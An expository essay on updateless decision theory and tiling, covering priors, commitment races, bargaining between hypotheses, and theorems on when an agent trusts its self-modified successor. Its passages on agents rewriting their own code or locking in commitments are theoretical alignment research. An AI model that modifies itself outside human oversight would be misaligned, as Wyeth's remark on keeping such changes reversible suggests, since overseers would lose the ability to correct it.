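Suppose that soon after it starts running, an agent assigns probability 0.9 to the claim that N, a certain odd number with 100 digits, is prime. This is a bad guess, because N is composite and only about one in 115 odd numbers of that size is prime. Every week, Omega asks the agent for 800 dollars if N is composite. If N is prime, Omega instead pays the agent 100 dollars, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid the 800 had N been composite. Under the early belief, a policy of paying has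 an expected value of 0.9 · 100 − 0.1 · 800 = 10 dollars a week. An agent that obeys this belief therefore pays 800 dollars a week forever, even after it has factored N.

If the agent uses its latest beliefs instead, it can miss out on money that its early beliefs would have earned it. Suppose Omega also makes its usual offer each week about a new digit of pi, asking for 10 dollars if the digit is odd and paying 100 if it is even. The agent works out the digit before it answers. With its latest beliefs, it refuses whenever the digit is odd, and Omega foresees this and never pays. With its early belief that the digit is odd with probability one half, the agent pays when asked, and gains 45 dollars a week on average if odd and even digits are equally common.

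| Beliefs the agent obeys | Weekly result, offer about N | Weekly result, offer about a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −800 | +45 on average |
| Latest | 0 | 0 |

Obeying early beliefs except where they turn out to be wrong doesn't help, because once the agent knows that a digit is odd, its early probability of one half looks wrong too. But one half was a sensible probability for somebody who hadn't calculated the digit, while 0.9 was never a sensible probability for N.

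### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto doubts that any general rule can draw this line. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he argues that letting a choice depend on a piece of information helps the agent respond well to its situation, but can also let others exploit the agent or set one possible version of the agent against another. Which effect is larger depends on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will choose to act on different information.

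An agent that could foresee every use of a fact would not face this trade-off. If it knew that the trillionth digit of pi would be useful only in a television quiz, it could resolve to calculate the digit when the host asked and ignore it otherwise. Real agents can't list every situation they will face. They also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. If that decision depends on what they have learned, they have already updated, and if it doesn't, they are following a policy they chose beforehand.

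An updateless agent can still act on what it learns, as it did with Dai's urn. According to its prior, the best policy already uses every observation correctly. The trade-off matters to someone who doubts the prior. Soto thinks we should doubt any prior an agent might adopt permanently, because a complex world will contain possibilities the prior left out.

A commenter on Soto's post defended the compromise of updating on all calculations and no observations, arguing that such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that the line between mathematical and empirical knowledge isn't sharp, though he granted that this may not matter in practice. He was more worried that other agents would ignore the line and take advantage of agents that respected it.

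### Commitment races

The game of Chicken shows how this could happen. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. If both swerve, each gets something between −1 and 0.

Suppose Alice can commit to going straight now or study the other driver, Bob, first. If she waits, she expects to find that he has committed, so she will have to swerve and get −1. If she commits now, Bob will find out and swerve, unless he has already committed without studying her, which has probability r. Committing now is worth −10r, which is better than −1 whenever r is below 1/10. At r = 0.05 it is worth −0.5, so she commits. If Bob reasons in the same way, he commits too, and they crash.

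Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes this danger in general terms. In his sense, an agent moves "first" if it commits before learning about the other agent's commitments, regardless of which agent commits earlier in time. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent that isn't logically omniscient has to decide how long to think before doing it.

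In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two agents think briefly about bargaining and then bind themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war. Kokotajlo isn't certain the problem is a big one, but he says he once resolved to be updateless and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

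Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Soto's account, arguing that a properly updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to information as its past self would have wanted. If Alice learns that Bob has committed to going straight, she doesn't have to swerve. Another commenter proposed that she go straight just often enough to make Bob wish he had coordinated with her. If they had tossed a coin to decide who would swerve, each would have averaged −0.5. If Alice goes straight with probability s against a committed Bob, he averages −10s, which is worse than −0.5 when s exceeds 0.05. At s = 0.06, Alice averages −1.54, compared with −1 if she always swerves.

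This policy deters Bob only if he considers it before he commits. If he commits without working out how Alice will respond, her policy makes both of them worse off. He may also have a different idea of a fair outcome and a policy of punishing hers. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can decide in advance which information to act on, but it has to decide this from its prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works best for agents whose priors are already similar. Soto doesn't expect greater intelligence alone to solve the problem, just as getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat a copy of oneself, because the copy improves too.

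### Making commitments from present knowledge

An ordinary learner can usually recover from a poor prior, since reasonable priors tend to agree after enough evidence. Cole Wyeth points out in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that an updateless agent cannot rely on this. He spent a week asking updateless decision theorists how early the prior should be, and found no agreement. The most demanding answer is a prior from before the agent existed, in case somebody examined its code when deciding whether to create it. An agent reasoning from that point would know only what it could determine about the universe by pure reason.

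Having the agent obey the beliefs it held shortly after its creation is less extreme, but then it is unclear why the agent doesn't make its commitments at that time. Wyeth answers that it can't think of them all at once. But UDT would also make this limited agent obey its early beliefs about mathematics. Wyeth writes that he would not build a robot that way, since an early mathematical error may leave it following a foolish strategy forever.

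He considers an evidential agent that uses everything it currently knows to choose policies for the future and then binds itself to them, an approach LessWrong readers call "Son of EDT". Suppose the agent has already factored N but hasn't calculated next year's digits of pi. It doesn't commit to paying 800 dollars, but it does commit to paying 10 when a digit is odd, so it gets the better result in both columns of the table. It still refuses an offer about a digit it calculated before it thought of committing.

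The result depends on when the agent binds itself. Wyeth admits that an agent free to rewrite itself might start doing so as soon as it is created, when it still believes that N is probably prime, and so make the bad guess permanent. He expects it to handle mathematical errors somewhat better than UDT does, because each time it rewrites itself it can use the mathematics it has done so far, and it may need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to rewrite itself. He also admits that this isn't a clean theory, since evidential decision theory doesn't tile and the agent might go through a series of increasingly strange modifications. He thinks it is clearly unsafe to let a new agent modify itself unless somebody can undo the changes and restart it.

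### Dai's list of open problems

Dai himself is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists seven problems that he had hoped to solve, or see others solve, before he mostly stopped working on decision theory:

1. Some values are indexical, meaning that they refer to "me" or "now". An agent with such values has reason to change them. UDT assumes that agents have none, but people seem to.
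2. Commitment races also arise over who works something out first, and it is unclear how to make the obvious form of updatelessness about logic work.
3. UDT treats different ways of reasoning about one's own place in the world as different preferences. It is unclear whether this is right or where the preferences come from.
4. A few causal agents can do better than the UDT agents around them.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for causal ones.
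6. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code. People don't have theirs, so it is unclear how they should reason about correlations between their decisions and other people's.
7. Nobody knows how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, or whether a definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

The fourth problem arises when agents meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing what kind of agent they face. Suppose nine in ten agents follow UDT and cooperate, while the rest follow causal decision theory and defect. With the payoffs used earlier, a UDT agent averages 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 and a causal agent averages 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 1 = 2.8, so a causal agent has no obvious reason to adopt UDT.

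Vanessa Kosoy replied that her research had made progress on several of these problems and supported the intuition behind UDT. Dai still considered most of them wide open, and said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy thinks the prior is subjective, since no prior does best in every universe. She expects to find a correct class of priors rather than a single correct prior, and any two priors in that class would differ by at most some constant factor.

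A constant-factor difference in prior probabilities does little lasting harm to a learner, because evidence eventually outweighs it. It matters more for agents that never update. If one such agent assigns probability 0.5 to the digit being even and another assigns a tenth of that, 0.05, the first always pays Omega and the second always refuses.

### Letting the agent revise its prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) let an agent replace its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. The agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior, as far as its past actions allow. This differs from conditioning, which can only change the probabilities of possibilities the agent already had in mind.

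In one version of Chicken, the other driver predicts Alice perfectly and moves first. She plans to go straight whatever he does, and expects him to foresee this and swerve. When he goes straight, it occurs to her that he might be a "crazy" driver who always does so. Let p be the probability of a crazy driver under her revised prior. Her original plan is worth −10p, and a plan to swerve whenever he goes straight is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10. A closed-minded Alice would ignore the new possibility and crash into any crazy driver she met.

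A normal driver can exploit Alice's open-mindedness by going straight on purpose, to make her think of crazy drivers. She then gets −1, while a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They prefer following the best policy, and in a discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* they defend this as a form of deference to a later self that is aware of more. But an open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded, for instance because others find a fixed policy easier to predict.

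The agent that misjudged N had always known that N might be composite, so it hasn't discovered a new possibility. In a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), one of the people who made the proposal explained that an agent could also revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting one. The agent could then learn how rare large primes are, decide that it should have started with a probability of 1/115 for N, and stop paying. It could leave its early probability for each digit at one half, and so do well on both offers.

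But the rarity of large primes is also a mathematical fact that the agent learns by thinking, just as it learns that N is composite. To be updateless about mathematics, the agent needs a reason to change its prior when it learns that large primes are rare but not when it learns that N is composite. Macé and colleagues take the method for setting priors as given and leave logical uncertainty for later work.

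Demski considers a simpler condition, Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent applies UDT with the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. For example, in week t it might use its beliefs from week √t. If it factored N in week 10, it stops paying in week 100. It also eventually stops paying an Omega who keeps asking about the same coin toss. When each offer is about a new digit, the agent continues to pay, because it calculates that digit only in the week of the offer and its beliefs from week √t don't include it.

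The function f is as arbitrary here as it was in policy selection, and Demski doesn't firmly endorse the condition. An imaginary critic in his essay objects that an agent which eventually updates would want to rewrite itself so that it never updates. Demski answers that this assumes the agent's prior is good. An agent with a broad prior gives weight to many absurd possibilities and may rewrite itself out of ignorance. He also wrote that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would keep their own decision theory, though he and colleagues sketched some results of this kind in 2025.

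Demski also asks what prior people should give a machine if they aren't sure which of two priors represents their own beliefs. If acting on an even mixture of the two would lead to disaster, they would want the machine to find out which one does. He thinks we are in a similar position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse. Deciding that requires some standard other than accuracy, since the most accurate prior would already assign probability 1 to the way Omega's coin lands.

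### Bargaining between hypotheses

Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested treating an updateless choice as a bargain between possibilities. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes this precise by dividing the prior into hypotheses H and using the Nash bargaining solution. The fallback, π₀, is the policy that an updateful agent would follow. Among policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, the agent picks the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses, of

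E(u | H, π) − E(u | H, π₀).

In Demski's example, people build a powerful machine without knowing whether they value puppies or rainbows, and they consider the two equally likely. The machine will soon find out which. If they value puppies, a world full of puppies is worth 90, and if they value rainbows, a world full of rainbows is worth 100. Making whatever they turn out to value averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 50, so UDT sensibly chooses the first policy.

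The answer changes if the value under each hypothesis also includes what the machine would have made had the other hypothesis been true. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis and 0 under the puppy hypothesis, for an average of 100. Making what people actually value still averages 95, so UDT makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Geometric UDT rejects this policy because it is worth 0 under the puppy hypothesis, while the fallback is worth 90. No policy improves on the fallback under both hypotheses. The fallback is also optimal under a slightly different prior, which gives puppies a probability of 10/19. Demski calls this the "fair" prior and the agent's own prior the "honest" one.

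The same rule stops the agent from paying 800 dollars a week because of N, since paying would lose money if N is composite. But it also makes the agent refuse a single offer about a digit of pi. The fallback yields 0 under both hypotheses, and paying would lose 10 dollars if the digit is odd. If Omega makes a second offer about the same digit with odd and even exchanged, paying on both yields 90 dollars under each hypothesis, and the product is 8,100. The agent therefore keeps a commitment only if it yields a gain under every hypothesis.

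The bargain depends heavily on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. If Omega asks about many digits and each hypothesis specifies all of them, one hypothesis makes every digit odd. It loses from any policy of paying, so it blocks the bargain. A similar problem arises if two hypotheses have exactly opposed utilities, because whatever benefits one harms the other. Any policy that harms neither gives both a gain of zero, so the product of the gains is zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer such a policy to the fallback, even if it benefits every other hypothesis.

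A commenter objected that always making rainbows is correct in the second version of the example, because under each hypothesis it doesn't matter which world the things are in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agrees that this would be correct if the even odds fully described what people want. But he thinks the odds express uncertainty about true values that people already have, and he would rather guarantee that those values are satisfied to some degree, whatever they are, than maximise an average over guesses. His proposal therefore assumes that such values, or a correct prior, exist for the agent to be uncertain about.

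### Delegating to a later self

Wyeth reports that Garrabrant sees the problem as closely analogous to alignment, the task of getting one agent to serve another's aims. Here, the two agents are the past and current selves of a single agent. On this view, the past self could leave a decision to the current self and trust it to pursue their shared aims with better judgement.

In the example, the past self might well want the current self to correct the bad guess about N, but not to refuse Omega just because this week's digit is odd. To follow these wishes, the current self must be able to separate its past self's goals from its past self's mistaken beliefs. The past self also needs some reason to trust the current self's judgement, which is the same problem as trusting a successor.

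## Trusting a successor by expected value

An agent that acts only on proofs has to show that whatever its successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem prevents this. An agent that maximises expected utility only has to compare the expected utility of leaving its successor alone with that of changing it, and it trusts the successor if no change looks better.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

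Demski and colleagues build on an observation that Stuart Armstrong made in 2013. Suppose we replace "φ is provable" in Löb's theorem with "φ has probability at least 0.9". The theorem would then say that if a system proves "if φ has probability at least 0.9, then φ", it also proves φ. There is a simple counterexample:

1. Let φ be the sentence 0 = 1. The system proves 0 ≠ 1, and it can prove that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability above 0.9.
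2. It can also prove that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. So it proves that 0 = 1 has a probability below 0.1.
3. It has therefore refuted "0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9". Since anything follows from a false assumption, it proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 0.9, then 0 = 1".
4. But a consistent system does not prove 0 = 1.

The corresponding argument fails for proofs. Peano arithmetic proves 0 ≠ 1, but it can't prove that nobody will ever find a proof of 0 = 1, because it would then prove its own consistency.

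Löb's derivation breaks down at the condition □A → □□A for the probabilistic agents that Christiano and others described in 2013, because these agents know their own probabilities only to within a margin. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.91 can be certain that this probability is above 0.9, but not that it is at least 0.91. For such an agent, Löb's steps lead to "if S has probability at least 0.91, then P", but S is "if S has probability at least 0.9, then P". The difference can be as small as one likes but never zero, so the derivation doesn't reach S.

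This removes an obstacle but gives no agent a reason to trust another. An earlier section described an agent that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects to become certain of φ later only if φ is false. Its present probabilities are coherent, but it has good reason to rewrite its later self. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced the 2013 result, Eliezer Yudkowsky cautioned that the Löbian obstacle remained. To remove it, researchers would need a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using that version.

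Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, he writes that probabilistic results can be strong enough and that their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks that maximising expected value describes agents better than proving each action safe.

### Rewriting one response

Demski and colleagues treat an agent as a series of moments, each making one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given a specific set of possible modifications to the later moment, it would not prefer to make any of them. The agent's design "tiles" if its earlier moments trust its later ones.

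A small version of the dam illustrates their formal model. A program sets a gate once in the morning and once in the evening. It can open or shut the gate each time, and these are its expected utilities for each pair of choices:

| | Evening: open | Evening: shut |
|---|---|---|
| Morning: open | 4 | 7 |
| Morning: shut | 6 | 10 |

In the morning, the program can also rewrite itself. For example, it can shut the gate and change its code so that it will shut the gate in the evening too, whatever it would otherwise have decided. We call this action the lock-in.

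In the model, every self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to. In the dam example, the rewriting is invisible, so the lock-in's counterpart is to shut the gate in the morning without rewriting anything.

A policy's effective version behaves the same way but doesn't modify itself. To find it, one replaces each self-modifying action with its double and writes into the policy the responses that the action would have forced. For a policy that uses the lock-in, the effective version is "shut in the morning, shut in the evening". Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends and gives a single result, which excludes modifications that undo one another or form a cycle. They also assume that modifications always succeed and can't depend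 on the contents of the existing policy.

### A short proof for whole policies

UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, needs only one assumption:

**Policy Fairness.** If two policies have the same effective version, they have the same expected utility.

Some assumption of this kind is needed because an environment could punish agents for keeping their design. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++.

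Any policy that involves rewriting has an effective version that involves none, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good. So no policy that involves rewriting is better than every policy that doesn't. For example, the lock-in policy is worth 10, and so is the policy of shutting the gate twice without rewriting anything.

We learn little about trust from this result, because UDT 1.1 chooses the morning and evening responses in the same calculation. The program in the morning therefore never has to rely on a decision it hasn't yet made.

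Policy Fairness also excludes Newcomb's problem with a slow predictor. Such a predictor might fill the opaque box for a program hard-coded to take one box, but not for one that makes the same choice after a long calculation, even though the two behave identically. An agent facing this predictor could have a good reason to rewrite itself.

### Adding coordination

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, so its earlier decisions have to rely on later ones. It can also fail to coordinate with itself. In the earlier problem with two buttons, it pressed red because it expected to press red the other time. If it could press green and also force its other press to be green, that would be worth 10 dollars, so it would rewrite itself to do this, and no theorem can prove that it wouldn't.

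Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good as the agent's own action in that situation. The button example violates this because pressing green twice is the best policy, but pressing green once looks worse than pressing red.

With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action:

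1. Suppose that in some situation it did. It would then take that action.
2. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good as the policy itself.
3. By Policy Coordination, the effective version's action in that situation looks at least as good as the self-modifying one.
4. But the effective version contains only ordinary actions, which contradicts step 1.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this proof either. The agent trusts itself because they assumed that it considers its own decisions good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They wanted a proof in which the agent reasons about how it makes decisions.

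### Trust through knowledge of the decision rule

Their main theorem replaces these assumptions with five others. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, in some other situation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its double, given that the agent was going to make the forced response anyway.
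- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Suppose the agent's response in one situation is whatever a search for the best pair of responses returns. The agent must expect its best action in the other situation to be worth at least as much as the best pair.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the evening action UDT 1.0 picks on its own is also the evening half of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will tell it to do.

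We can see how these work together in a poor modification, where the dam program opens the gate in the morning and forces itself to open it in the evening.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth 4, the value of opening the gate both times.
2. If the gate is going to be open in the evening, the best ordinary action in the morning is to shut it, which is worth 6.
3. The best pair in the whole table is worth 10.
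4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the program expects at least 10 if it shuts the gate in the morning and then does whatever the search for the best pair returns.
5. By Action Coordination, this is the same as doing whatever UDT 1.0 recommends in the evening.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the program is already certain that it will do that. So it expects at least 10 from shutting the gate in the morning, with no further assumption about the evening.

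The modification is worth 4 and an ordinary action is worth at least 10, so the program does not modify itself. For the lock-in, the argument starts from a value of 10 instead of 4, and the same steps show that the lock-in is no better than shutting the gate directly. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for the lock-in, so the program may be indifferent between the two options. If it is, any small loss of value from rewriting itself would make it prefer to shut the gate directly.

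The program in this proof uses a general fact about its later self, as the Vingean principle requires, and does not have to write down its evening action. It also uses the same prior at both times, since an updateless agent never replaces its prior. It therefore doesn't have to determine whether its later beliefs will be better or worse than its present ones, which is a large part of what makes trust difficult for agents that learn.

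Demski and colleagues also give an earlier version of the theorem, which requires that an agent never change its view of what is best in one situation after learning how it responds in another. This condition holds at the dam, where shutting the gate in the evening is better whatever happened in the morning. It would fail if, for example, the gate should be open exactly once a day. The main theorem requires only that the evening action chosen on its own be the evening action in the best pair of morning and evening actions.

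### Knowing how good a move will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose the program is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening, but hasn't yet done the evening's calculation. It gives a probability of 0.8 to the answer being "shut". Shutting the gate in the morning is then worth

0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 6 = 9.2.

The lock-in is still worth 10, so the program rewrites itself. It knows its decision rule, and the rule will give the right answer, but the program isn't certain what that answer will be. If it had been certain that the calculation would return "shut", rewriting itself and leaving the decision to the rule would have had equal expected value.

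In such a small problem, the program could do the calculation straight away. An agent that could face many situations can't work through them all in advance, and it would have a similar reason to fix any response it was unsure about.

Demski and colleagues point out that the assumption literally requires an agent only to know or overestimate the value of its later action, not to know which action it will take. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. If two evening actions were tied for best, the program could be sure of getting 10 without knowing which it would take. At the dam, only one evening action leads to 10, so the program can be sure of getting 10 only if it is sure it will take that action.

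An agent could also overestimate the value of its later decisions. If the program expected 12 from shutting the gate in the morning and following UDT 1.0 in the evening, it would satisfy the assumption and not modify itself. The theorem therefore shows when an agent trusts itself, without establishing that the trust is justified.

### What the modifications leave out

In the earlier version of the dam example, a program considered installing a faster successor. The theorem doesn't cover this decision, because a new program changes many responses at once and calculates them differently. Under Limited Self-Modification, the old program can fix only a single response to an action it names in advance.

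Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to relax this restriction considerably. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. If a change affects infinitely many of an agent's responses, the agent can't see all the consequences in a finite time, so it can't learn from experience whether such changes are good.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 framework could make this rigorous, but only for an idealised agent. Demski and colleagues describe their theorems as sketches.

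### An earlier result for logical inductors

*Seeking Collaborators* describes an earlier tiling result by Sam Eisenstat, for agents with computable beliefs, as limited. Eisenstat's agent uses a logical inductor. Each day it chooses 0 or 1, and a computable function turns the whole infinite sequence of choices into a utility. The function is continuous, so for any margin of error, the choices up to some day determine the utility to within that margin. Because later choices matter less and less, the theorem rescales the utility each day. Otherwise, the gain from any change would shrink to nothing and the result would be trivial.

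In the long run, the agent expects no gain from letting another program make its next k choices, where k is fixed and the program can compute its choices quickly. Like the main theorem of Demski and colleagues, this result needs an assumption about how the agent values decisions it hasn't made. The agent must value "I take some action" as highly as the specific action that looks best, even if another program made up to k of its earlier choices.

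This assumption can fail when someone predicts the agent. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes a causal agent playing matching pennies against a powerful predictor. The agent keeps losing and noticing that the other side of the coin would have won. It comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each, but values "I pick one of them" at 0 because it has learned that it always loses. An evidential agent values all three at 0.

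Eisenstat's agent reasons causally because its utility function takes only a list of actions as input. To judge a past action, it changes that action in the list and recalculates the utility without changing any prediction of the action. It learns to take the ten dollars in the five-and-ten problem and to cross Troll Bridge, but it also learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The agent can compare itself only with fairly simple programs. The proof requires the agent to write out the other program's choices in advance, so those choices can't depend on the program's surroundings or on the inductor's prices. The agent therefore isn't relying on a successor it can't predict.

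The restriction to a fixed number of steps is another difficulty. The agent's beliefs are accurate only in the limit, so each further step of trust adds a small error. The agent is like a swimmer on a beach who wants to reach an island that keeps getting further away. She may believe that anyone who kept swimming would reach it, and still not set out because she isn't sure that she would keep swimming at every stage.

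*Probabilistic Tiling* describes nine obstacles of this kind. For example, an agent that forgets things can't rely on its later opinions, because its later self will judge with less information. An agent also gets no feedback about a rewrite it never makes.

The post proposes a different proof that involves looking only one step ahead, so errors have less chance to build up. The proof assumes that the agent can find out what a rival program would do and copy it. For example, if an environment rewards performing the hamster dance, an agent that isn't sure of the steps may want to hand control to a program that knows them. If the agent can calculate the program's next move, it can make that move itself and keep its own way of deciding.

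The proof fails if the agent explores, because it relies on the later agent always taking the action with the highest expected value. But without exploration, the agent's expectations about actions it never takes can be nonsense, as in the cosmic ray example. The post leaves this conflict unresolved. In the comments, a reader questioned the assumption that the agent trusts its later expectations under every condition, and the author became less confident of it.

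Neither approach yet has everything an account of trust needs. Eisenstat's agent has beliefs that a program can compute, but it reasons causally and compares itself with simple rivals. The agent of Demski and colleagues reasons updatelessly and doesn't have to predict its later actions outright, but its beliefs are idealised.

### When any action may damage the agent

Demski and colleagues' earlier model set self-modifying actions apart from other actions and gave them known, certain effects. They noted as a weakness that self-modifications in this model always succeed. In Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent instead gives every action some probability of disrupting its own computation. He calls this an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026).

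This is closer to the position of an agent inside its world. If the dam program opens a gate, the water might flood the room where its computer is. Opening the gate could therefore change what the program does in the evening, even though it isn't an attempt at self-modification. An agent that had to sort its actions into ordinary and self-modifying ones couldn't put this one in either group.

### A claim that the gap closes with learning

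*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), an unsigned and unrefereed web draft, tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. It allows the agent's expectation to fall short of the best pair's value by some ε and concludes that the agent then prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε.

This part is easy to check because the original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the later steps don't change the error. In the dam example, the program that was 80 per cent sure of its evening action expected 9.2 instead of 10. So ε is 0.8, which is exactly the margin by which the program prefers the lock-in.

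The draft's main claim is that ε shrinks to zero on average if the agent faces the same decision repeatedly. The argument uses BRIAs, Oesterheld and colleagues' agents, which test whether hypotheses deliver the payoffs they promise. For each pair of actions, one hypothesis recommends the pair and promises slightly less than the pair's average payoff. At the dam, a hypothesis that recommends shutting the gate twice might promise 9.9. If the pair yields 10 on average whenever the agent tests it, the agent can't reject the hypothesis, so it must learn to get an average payoff of at least about 9.9.

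Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure also required the agent to be certain of the results of its calculations. The draft lets the agent learn these results as well and adds their errors to ε. This requires further assumptions. One is that the agent's probabilities for its morning actions don't depend on what it does in the evening, which is awkward when one algorithm makes both choices.

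The draft describes two ways to avoid this requirement. One is to consider only decisions where the agent's morning action is best whatever it does in the evening, as with shutting the gate at the dam. The agent might then miss a better result outside this class. The other is to have the agent commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. It could then learn what the lock-in would achieve by shutting the gate both morning and evening, without rewriting itself.

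The draft calls the result of this second method unconditional, but its theorem assumes fairness, modifications that change one response, and payoffs with stable averages. Committing to explore also brings back the danger that a single trial is fatal.

An average that tends to zero also gives weak protection against a permanent change. Suppose the program prefers the lock-in by 0.8 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and never on other days. Its average preference for rewriting itself tends to zero, as the draft requires, but if the lock-in is available on day 10, the program may take it, and the rewritten response then stays in place. Even if the proofs are correct, they would not show that such a program keeps its design.

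The draft also assumes that the agent and its successor use the same logical inductor. A successor with its own inductor would have different prices, and the draft leaves open how the agent should then value its successor's decisions. MATS's mentor profile *Abram Demski* outlines a project on the similar question of when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the other progress in AI. Unlike the agents in Demski's theorems, both would update on what they learn.
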